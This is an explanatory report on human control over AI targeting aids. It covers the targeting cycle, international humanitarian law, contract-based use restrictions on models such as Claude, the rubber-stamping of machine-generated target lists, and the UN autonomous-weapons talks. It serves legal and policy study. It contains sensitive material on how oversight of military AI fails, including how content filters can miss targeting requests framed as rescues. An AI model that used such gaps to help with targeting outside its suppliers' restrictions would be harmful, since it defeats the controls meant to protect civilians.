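# Meaningful human control over AI-supported targeting decisions

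## AI targeting aids, human control and the chain of suppliers

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but formally leaves the decision to attack to a person. The data may include satellite images, drone video, phone signals or social media posts. Armed forces have used simpler aids for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, mention programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always return the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a blog article from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes such systems as fully integrated into current conflicts, mostly in the planning before a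 strike.

A person still approves the attack, at least formally. The subject includes both what law and doctrine require of that person and how private companies supply the models. These companies sell their models with conditions on their use, but often cannot see how they are used once they are inside another firm's product or on a classified network (a government computer system for secret information). Companies, ministries and lawyers disagree about whether such conditions can guarantee any human control.

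### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose an army suspects that a warehouse holds rockets. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), and NATO's equivalent, *AJP-3.9* (2021), describe much the same targeting process, although doctrines divide it into steps differently and the steps overlap and repeat.

Targeting starts with finding a possible target, for example when a drone films lorries at a warehouse. AI can help at this stage by flagging the lorries in more video than any team of analysts could watch. Analysts then have to identify the building. NATO's standard, positive identification, means reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective, and it covers both what the target does and where it is. When the target is a person, what they do is the harder of the two to establish. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon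 Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe systems that single out a person because data on their habits correlate with the habits of existing suspects, which shows only that the person resembles those suspects.

The next step is the target nomination, a proposal to consider a particular person or object for attack. American staff nominate the warehouse twice, first for study, when they open an electronic folder on it, and again when a command wants it struck in a given period. Software can generate and rank the nominations. An officer with forty folders to read in one shift starts at the top, so the ranking determines which targets get human attention.

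Checking a target involves several tasks. Intelligence agencies may vet the target, though American doctrine makes vetting optional, and an agency's doubts do not restrict the commander's authority to engage. A validation board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Staff check whether the target is on the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, match a weapon to the target, and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. AI can help with that estimate, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure, and Blanchard and Bruun note that an American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition.

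A commander then approves, rejects or amends the list of targets. NATO commanders may delegate this authority if their orders permit it. Where civilians may die, *JP 3-60* rules out a decision reached "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". This sentence concerns casualty estimates and is only doctrine, but it bars what many critics of AI targeting fear. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, warns that numbers such as a preset cutoff for civilian casualties already overshadow humanitarian concerns, and that the speed and scale of AI may entrench this habit.

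The crew confirms the identification again before it strikes. Analysts then assess the damage, using software if they have it, and may recommend a second attack.

For a fleeting target, the same steps run in parallel. *JP 3-60* accepts that one aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete nearly all of them, with a much shorter approval process. Haste in targeting therefore predates AI, but the newer software can send many more nominations to the approving officer at once.

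### When a decision aid works like an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. ICRC (2021) distinguishes these weapons by the fact that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. Such a weapon does not need AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision aid is used at many more points in the targeting cycle but does not itself attack anything. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it.

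The same equipment can sometimes serve as either a decision aid or an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration and orders can determine which kind of system an army has. They also point to experimental programmes that connect a decision aid to fire control, so that the aid can cue a weapon automatically.

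A hurried review can erase the difference between a targeting aid and an autonomous weapon, even if the system itself doesn't change. If a system nominates 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40 of the errors lets ten bad strikes through. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each target and looks only at what the system displays may catch almost none. Close to 50 bad strikes would then go through, roughly as many as an autonomous weapon would have carried out with the same data. Blanchard and Bruun call a system used this way a de facto autonomous weapon. In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), Nadibaidze cites accounts from Gaza in which people appear to have rubber-stamped targets within seconds.

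Soldiers and lawyers usually describe human control in terms of a loop. Wood (2026) defines a person in the loop as someone with a direct role in the decision. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can override it at any time. When the person is off the loop, nobody can guide or override the system after deployment. A decision aid puts a human in the loop by definition, but that does not ensure control. Wood observes that an operator may have to press the button for every weapon release and still not understand the situation or the machine well enough to control anything.

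Meaningful human control is the usual name for the missing element: the demand that people have enough information, time and authority to decide on a use of force themselves. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons. No treaty defines it, and US policy speaks instead of "appropriate levels of human judgment". One obstacle to it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. (People can also err the other way and distrust sound output.)

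Wood argues that control need not be exercised at the moment of attack. Someone who sets a thermostat in the morning controls the temperature all day, and a commander who fixes the limits of a weapon's use before launch controls the weapon in the same way. That seems right if the commander understands those limits. The argument is weaker for a system that nominates people by correlation, because an officer can set a threshold on a score without knowing what produces a high score. Wood also assumes that everyone acts in good faith, which is fair in ethics but doesn't help anyone trying to determine whether a promise is binding.

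### What a reviewer needs

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, uses the term "human rubber stamp" for someone who launches an attack based solely on a system's output. Its annex of sixteen preliminary recommendations describes the alternative fairly concretely.

The ICRC wants users to cross-check the system's output against all other intelligence reasonably available, and never to base a legal assessment on the output alone. This is harder when several systems feed one another, because an error in one can spread through the whole process. If the nomination of the warehouse and the estimate of civilians inside it both come from the same misread video, their agreement is not independent evidence that either is correct.

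The reviewer also needs time. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, argues that control is meaningful only if the operator has enough time to understand the incoming information and decide. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points. Armies buy these systems largely for speed, so following this advice means giving up some of that benefit.

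To be competent, users need training in how their particular system generates outputs, where it fails, and how its users tend to over-trust it. Screen design also matters, because training cannot make up for a display that overwhelms the user.

Human control also depends on the authority to refuse. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) rejects "human in the loop" as too weak a safeguard and calls for a system that lets authorised staff reject an output without breaking the workflow and automatically escalates ambiguous cases. Software can provide only part of this, because a reviewer whose refusals count against a daily quota of targets is not really free to refuse.

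Last, somebody has to answer for the decision afterwards. That requires a record of the model version, data and rules behind each output, and of who approved it. The ICRC also recommends a procedure for suspending a system that proves unreliable, and a review after each operation that covers both whether the system worked and how users responded to it.

Whether these conditions would be enough is disputed. The ICRC thinks that careful use of decision aids could reduce harm to civilians, for example by alerting troops to their presence. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to halt AI target recommendations until international rules exist, because the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation". Much of this disagreement depends on whether armies use the time the software saves to check targets or to strike more of them.

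### From the model developer to the unit

Several organisations may stand between the people who train a model and the people who act on its output. The developer trains the model and writes the use restrictions, the policy or contract terms that forbid certain uses. A prime contractor holds the contract with the government and builds the model into its own product, perhaps a map that shows nominations. A cloud host runs the software on its servers. The defence ministry buys the product and sets the rules for it, and a military unit uses it.

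According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude model reached the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) through a 2024 deal with the software firm Palantir, which supplied the secure platform, and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the cloud.

Suppliers further from the military unit know less about how their products are used. The unit knows what it struck and why, but the developer may not know what users typed into its system. Each contract covers only adjacent parties in the chain, so a developer's restriction binds the ministry only if the contracts in between pass it on. The volume of use also makes supervision harder. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million Department of Defense personnel had used the department's general-purpose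 AI platform within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of these prompts are presumably office work, but there are too many to check by hand for forbidden uses.

### Where limits come from, and how to test them

International humanitarian law binds states and soldiers regardless of the terms of a supplier's contract. It requires feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to spare civilians before and during an attack, and no army can change it alone. But its rules are general, which is a weakness when they are applied to AI targeting aids. For example, states that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far that duty covers decision aids.

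Military policy, such as doctrine and directives, can be far more specific, but it is also easier to undo because the ministry that wrote it can change it. In January 2026 the Department of Defense issued an AI strategy memorandum that labelled testing and other oversight steps "blockers" and set up a Barrier Removal Board to waive them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, objects that this turns governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The memorandum also mandated "any lawful use" clauses, contract terms that let the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

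Contracts bind only their parties, but they can cover details that no treaty mentions. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) presents purchasing as a way for states to turn legal and policy aims into concrete requirements before a system exists. Suppliers can use contracts too. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the US government most commonly buys AI as ordinary commercial software, and that federal rules for such purchases limit its power to demand more than commercial buyers customarily get. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

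Technical controls make a forbidden act harder to carry out, rather than punishing it afterwards. For example, a model may refuse a request, or a system may have no connection to any weapon. Tillipman (2026) suggests that a supplier which keeps control of a cloud-only deployment may constrain the government more than an express restriction would. However, a filter can act only on what it can recognise, and a request to count the people in a building looks much the same before a rescue as before a strike.

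A guarantee is enforceable if it imposes a duty and someone other than the party bound by it can detect a breach, then stop it or have it remedied. Four questions show how close a law, directive or contract term comes to this standard.

1. What exactly does it require or forbid? "Human oversight" could mean an hour with the evidence or one click.
2. Who can see a breach? If only the unit and its commanders can, everyone else depends on their candour.
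3. Who can stop it? A supplier may learn of a misuse and have no means of switching the model off.
4. What legal consequence follows, and can the bound party change the rule alone? A ministry that can waive its own directive has made a commitment of a different kind from a state that has ratified a treaty.

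## The law of armed conflict: who must verify a target

The rules for choosing targets are mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. Its drafters had artillery and aircraft in mind, and no article mentions software. Officers therefore have to use its general duties about people, buildings and attacks to work out how far to trust a machine's recommendation.

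### What the Protocol requires, step by step

Article 48 contains the principle of distinction. The warring parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, who keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Because of this time limit, any list of names may include people who have regained their protection. On the usual reading, a farmer who fires a mortar on Monday and ploughs his field on Thursday has regained his protection by Thursday, unless he belongs to an armed group. A score based on months of phone records may not reflect that change.

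Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of rockets meets both conditions. Once the enemy has moved the rockets out and has no plan to return, it is a civilian building again, even if it is still in the target folder.

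Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 applies the same rule to objects, but only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, so it protects a warehouse less clearly. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, writing in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, quote Red Cross guidance that the standard must reflect the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances. This depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to one's own troops or to protected people, so a soldier under fire can act with less certainty than a staff officer who has spent three weeks compiling a list.

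Article 57 then sets out the attacker's precautions. All military operations require "constant care" to spare civilians. For attacks, the article puts the following duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack":

1. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no special protection covers it.
2. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
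3. They must not launch the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This is the rule of proportionality.

Attackers must also warn civilians if circumstances permit, and when several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The Protocol does not limit this duty to those who plan or decide on attacks, so a drone operator who sees children enter the target building cannot leave the matter to whoever approved the strike.

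The duty to verify applies to "the objectives to be attacked", meaning each target. A test report showing that the software generally performs well does not establish that a particular house is a military objective, though it may help a ministry decide whether to buy the software.

### Who plans or decides, and how much care is enough

Delegates negotiating the Protocol argued over the phrase "plan or decide". Switzerland objected that it might give junior officers responsibilities that belonged to their seniors, and Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden raised similar worries. A large majority still wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide alone. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts this history and reads the phrase as covering every level of command and decision-making.

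On that reading, the duty probably reaches the analyst who forwards a machine's nomination and the board that validates it, as well as the commander who approves the strike. The danger is that each assumes somebody else has checked. Jensen uses the scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot sent to bomb a position that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. The pilot has to rely on that earlier work. But DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge's view that the human at the end of the chain is expected under the law to make the last assessment of proportionality. The two positions are compatible if the pilot may rely on the cell for what the cell could see, but must respond to whatever only the pilot can see. A model developer who never hears of the strike seems to fall outside the phrase.

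The duty extends only to what is feasible. In a declaration reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, Algeria interpreted this as what is feasible given the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Better tools can therefore raise the standard. If an army owns software that maps where civilians are sheltering, checking the map before a planned strike is probably feasible, and ignoring it becomes hard to defend. Leins and Durham make the same point about new ways of gathering information, but they also ask whether commanders can be expected to scrutinize data that private companies own and process. An officer may be unable to tell whether a commercial satellite feed was badly calibrated or tampered with.

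Courts and military lawyers judge the decision by the standard of a reasonable commander. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test excludes hindsight, so it protects an officer who checked properly and was deceived. Because reasonable use of information includes examining it, the test gives much less protection to an officer who never opened the target file.

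### States outside the Protocol, and the American manual

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Both are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. Jensen rejects any legal requirement of human control but treats the precautions in Article 57(2) as customary law that binds every state. The Red Cross's study of customary law, which Blanchard and Bruun cite for the rules on targeting, covers distinction, proportionality, verification, the choice of weapons and the duty to cancel an attack. According to the study, these rules also apply to wars against armed groups, and the Protocol does not cover most of those wars.

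The rule for cases of doubt is less settled. According to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, the legal guide for American forces, originally stated in 2015 that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. Another post in the Lieber Institute series says the department feared that a presumption would reward fighters who hide among civilians and so put more civilians at risk. An Army legal handbook quoted by Lawfare said that, in practice, the United States applied one test to all targets, good faith based on the information available at the time.

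In July 2023 the US Department of Defense reversed its position in an update to its Law of War Manual. Under the update, commanders "must presume" that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and cited a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets. She added that the law does not stop personnel from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. The Manual represents the department's view and not necessarily that of the whole US government.

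The Protocol and the Manual still differ in wording, and the difference matters for AI. Under the Protocol, a person stays protected when there is doubt. The Manual, as quoted in the Lieber Institute series, treats the presumption of protection as the "starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgment, and information that "indicates" a military objective displaces it. If "indicates" covers any evidence at all, a classifier removes the presumption from everyone it flags. The new section on verification suggests a stricter reading, and so does the requirement of good faith, at least for a commander who knows how often the flags are wrong.

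### Does the law require a human judgment?

The ICRC holds that the law requires individuals to make the legal determinations. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but the humans using it must comply with the law and remain accountable. A commander deciding whether a strike is proportionate can use a computerised casualty estimate as one source, but it cannot replace the commander. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) go further and argue that existing law can already be read as requiring meaningful human control over decision aids. They see the reviewer primarily as a fail-safe who catches errors the system cannot, so a signature on every strike does not by itself meet the requirement.

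One argument for this side is that the law's terms are vague. Whether harm is "excessive" depends on weighing lives against military advantage, and there are no agreed units for either. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a learning system needs precisely labelled examples, which a deliberately vague rule can hardly supply. The vagueness may also be useful because it lets others challenge a commander's reasoning afterwards.

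Jensen replies that Article 57 prescribes an analysis and does not specify who or what must perform it. If a machine could one day perform the analysis better than a person, insisting on the person would lead to more civilian deaths. He wants the standard to be the "best application possible" rather than the best that is humanly possible. The US took a similar position in 2019, when Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that human control can be a useful means of implementing distinction, proportionality and precautions, but that it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

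Greece and Germany disagree. They have told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that the law requires a degree of human control, but they have not said in much detail what that control consists of.

Jensen's argument depends on someone knowing that the machine performs better in the war being fought. The ICRC gives reasons to doubt that anyone will know this. Enemies deceive sensors and change their behaviour once fighting starts, so a system's training data can quickly lose their value.

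Jensen also writes about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. With a decision aid, a person still decides on the attack, so Article 57 binds that person on either view, and the disagreement is only about how much he or she may rely on the machine. Suppose a system with an excellent record in the current war identifies a rocket launcher in empty desert, and an officer approves the strike after ten seconds. The strike meets Jensen's test if the system and the officer have together completed the analysis. The ICRC would want the officer to consider any other information reasonably available, but in empty desert there may be little, and ten seconds may be enough.

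If the system produces a list of names with an unknown number of errors, and the officer again spends ten seconds on each, the process fails both tests because neither the person nor the software has verified anything. For such decision aids, the ICRC's conclusion follows even if one rejects its premise about human judgment. The premise would matter more if a system had a proven record against human targets and an army wanted to remove the reviewer.

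DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, reaches a similar conclusion based on policy. He writes that the United States has not expressly adopted a universal standard for AI in targeting. He wants the Department of Defense to adopt meaningful human control, which he thinks it already applies in a disjointed form.

### An invented example: 6,700 names

In a hypothetical example, an army runs a classifier over the 100,000 residents of a city, 2,000 of whom are fighters. The classifier catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It therefore flags 1,800 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so only 27% of the people it flags are fighters.

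A seller could truthfully call this classifier 95% accurate, since it sorts 94,900 of the 100,000 residents correctly. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The base rate, the share of fighters in the population, is so low that there are 49 civilians for every fighter, and even a small error rate among civilians produces more false flags than true ones. In a district where 20% of residents were fighters, about 82% of the people the same classifier flagged would be fighters. A reviewer can therefore learn little from an accuracy figure without knowing where the army has used the system.

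The benefit of the review depends on what the reviewer looks at. In the table, all the fighters and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are assumed to be adult men.

| Review | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every name | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Approves every adult man | 1,800 | 2,450 | 42% |
| Uses separate evidence; approves 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians | 1,620 | 490 | 77% |
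| Uses separate evidence; approves 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians | 1,620 | 49 | 97% |

No treaty sets 95% certainty as sufficient, but the figure helps show the size of the task. Before review, the odds that a flagged person is a fighter are 1,800 to 4,900, or about 0.37 to 1. Certainty of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To reach that level, the reviewer needs evidence about 52 times as likely to turn up for a fighter as for a civilian, and it must be separate from what the classifier used. If the software flagged a man because of his phone contacts, rereading those contacts adds almost nothing, but a recent sighting of him at a firing position might add a great deal.

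Such evidence takes time to find. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days would need about six weeks to spend an hour on each name. One analyst spending twenty seconds per name could finish in 37 hours but would verify very little.

An army may argue that six weeks was not feasible. To help judge this argument, Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent time pressure, as when a nuclear missile may land within thirty minutes of launch, and induced time pressure, as when superiors expect staff to keep pace with the machine. Most of the pressure in the invented city is induced, since the army chose to generate 6,700 names. If it can check only 500 of them properly, the natural reading of Article 57 is that it may attack only people among those 500. Even after correctly identifying a target, the officer still has to weigh the harm to the people nearby.

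### Weapons reviews and software that only recommends

A legal review could reveal some of these errors before a war. Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Blanchard and Bruun question whether decision aids do, particularly components such as critical software, because a decision aid informs a legal assessment but does not carry one out.

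The ICRC argues that AI built into a weapon is part of the "means" of warfare and that AI influencing how forces use a weapon is part of the "method". It says states must therefore review decision aids that form part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. It adds that they should review all other decision aids that bear on the use of force or detention, at least as good practice. The argument is persuasive for software routinely used to nominate targets. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a ministry bought for office work and an intelligence cell later began using to summarise reports on suspects.

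The ICRC recommends repeating the review whenever an army uses the system in a new way or changes how it functions. It also wants reviewers to consider how users behave, including automation bias. The example of the invented city shows why both matter, since a classifier that passed a review for use on a military base could be mostly wrong in a town. But Article 36 does not provide for an outside inspector or require states to publish the result. It binds only parties to the Protocol, and it is disputed whether customary law imposes a similar duty. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

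### When an officer approves a wrong nomination

A breach of Article 57 makes the state responsible, but does not automatically make anyone a criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Article 30 of the Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused wanted the result or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges interpreted "would occur in the ordinary course of events" to mean that the result was virtually certain.

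An officer who checks a nomination carefully but is deceived commits no crime. An officer who approves one in seconds usually commits no crime either if they honestly believe the target is a fighter, because carelessness does not amount to intent. Other courts may be stricter. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted in the Galić case that recklessness could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, and military law can punish ordinary negligence as dereliction of duty.

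Amoroso and colleagues argue that an army which uses a system with a known error rate of about 10%, the figure reported for one Israeli system in Gaza, accepts the "virtual certainty" of hitting people it may not lawfully attack. They conclude that individuals can be criminally responsible for this where the conduct amounts to a war crime. The arithmetic supports their argument for long lists. If each nomination has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a list of 100 has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing no errors.

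The same arithmetic is weaker evidence against someone who approves a single name, because the chance of error for that name is 10%, far from virtual certainty. Even in the invented city, where the chance is 73%, an analyst could say that each individual might have been a fighter. The person who sees the whole list and orders strikes on it, usually someone more senior, knows with near certainty that it contains errors. A defence lawyer would also argue that a commander who hopes to hit only fighters is not directing attacks against civilians, however many errors he tolerates. Amoroso and colleagues support their view with scholarship rather than a court judgment on a targeting aid, so the point remains open.

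The senior officer can be held liable through command responsibility only if a subordinate committed a crime. Under Article 28 of the Statute, military commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a far easier standard to meet than virtual certainty. But if the analyst made an honest mistake, there is no underlying crime, and software is not a subordinate. Prosecutors would then have to prove the commander's own intent in ordering the strikes or designing the process.

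This gives armies a reason not to measure their error rates, because a review after each operation, of the kind the ICRC recommends, would produce the knowledge that a prosecutor needs.

Employees of the company that built the model are even less likely to be criminally liable. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime, including by providing the means, must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Selling a general-purpose model while suspecting that someone may misuse it would rarely meet that test.

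### Who can enforce these duties

Outsiders can see the damage and count the dead, but compliance with Article 57 depends on what the attacker knew and did beforehand. The evidence for that is in classified target folders, software logs and the memories of the staff. The Protocol's international fact-finding commission can investigate only with the consent of the states concerned. The law of armed conflict also gives a software supplier no right to inspect the strikes its product supported.

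Stopping an unlawful attack is mostly up to the attacking army. The Protocol requires armed forces to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law. Military lawyers advise commanders on targets, but the commander decides. These checks depend on the government maintaining them. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the US Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms meant to limit harm to civilians. American forces were still equally bound by the duties in Article 57(2), but the department had fewer people to insist on them.

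Legal consequences come late, if at all. One state can sue another at the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court can try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory, but it must defer to genuine national proceedings and relies on governments to make arrests.

No state can repeal these rules alone, but each can change its own interpretation of them. In 2015 the Department of Defense denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. By 2023 it was instructing its commanders to apply one. It did not need any other government's agreement to change its Manual, and it could reverse the change the same way.

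## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The law of armed conflict has no explicit rule on how much control people must keep over machines that pick targets, and many governments want a treaty that sets one. States have discussed the idea in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they agreed to keep drafting until 2028, without settling whether the result will be legally binding. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a binding text might do little to regulate software that only recommends targets.

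### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The campaign group Article 36, named after the article of Additional Protocol I on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the group's early work distinguished meaningful control from perfunctory control. The group was less concerned with who pressed the button than with whether that person could interpret the information behind the attack. This distinction applies to decision aids at least as well as to autonomous weapons.

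Others have since defined the idea differently. The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control", but Amoroso and colleagues treat it as one of the more authoritative attempts to make the concept concrete. The ICRC position requires that users be able to judge whether a weapon's design or situation confines it to legitimate military targets, and to step in if necessary. This means limiting how long, over what area and at what scale the weapon operates.

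Amoroso and Tamburrini had earlier started from the person rather than the weapon. In their account, the human catches the machine's failures, answers for the result, and acts as a moral agent in the use of force.

CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, published by the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, describes a session at which both countries objected to naming human control as a critical issue. In 2019 the members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. These affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans stay responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles mention "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but they do not use the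 phrase "meaningful human control".

### The draft text

A group of governmental experts, open to all members, was responsible for the drafting. In 2021 the members asked it to elaborate "possible measures" (CCW, 2022). In 2023 they went further and asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). That wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or only a political statement.

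Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group, kept revising a "rolling text" of these elements, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording looks like a compromise, since "judgement" is the American term, "control" is the campaigners', and "context-appropriate" appears where "meaningful" might have. It also allows for practical differences, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea may need less supervision than a weapon circling over a town. But the phrase sets no minimum, and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025.

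At the same session, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 countries backed this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria warned that a poor definition adopted only to reach consensus could damage the debate for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

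The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the August 2026 draft for capturing much of the discussion. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to in den Bosch's statement to a preparatory committee (UN transcript, 2026). By then the text had changed. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a press report that American and Russian diplomats reworked the draft in the last 15 hours and deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) lists human review of AI-selected targets among the deletions.

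Both articles seem to draw on the same anonymously sourced account, so they do not confirm each other. If that account is right, the diplomats cut the provision that came closest to addressing the problem of decision aids. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report understated the group's progress, but still considered it enough to start negotiations.

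### Why a system that only recommends falls outside

Paragraph 25 of the September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components. The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, and must do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The condition about intervention excludes decision aids. If software identifies a warehouse and ranks it first, and an officer then approves the strike, a human has intervened. This is true whether the officer spent an hour on the file or two seconds, because the definition does not test the quality of the intervention. Even the de facto autonomous weapons that Blanchard and Bruun describe therefore fall outside the text.

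The boundary is less clear for software connected to weapons. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari compares the September wording with earlier drafts. The draft of 18 December 2025, preserved in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination. Under that wording, a military weather station could send data to a missile battery without becoming part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The September text requires only that the components are "operating together". The chair said this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the part that finds or validates a target may change from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon.

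The word "capable" broadens the definition further. Sari points out that, read literally, it might cover a sensor or program merely because it could feed into an autonomous attack, and states might then have to review that sensor or program under Article 36. The same reading could cover a targeting aid wired to fire control, even if operators approve every strike, because the combined system could attack without them. It would not cover an aid that sends its list to a screen and has no link to any weapon. States have not said whether they meant to include even the wired aid.

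### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members decided the next step at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and sees this as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons. The date suggests that this was the vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which comes before the full Assembly's. Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so the vote did not oblige any state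 to negotiate. Unlike in the CCW, no single state can veto a resolution in the Assembly.

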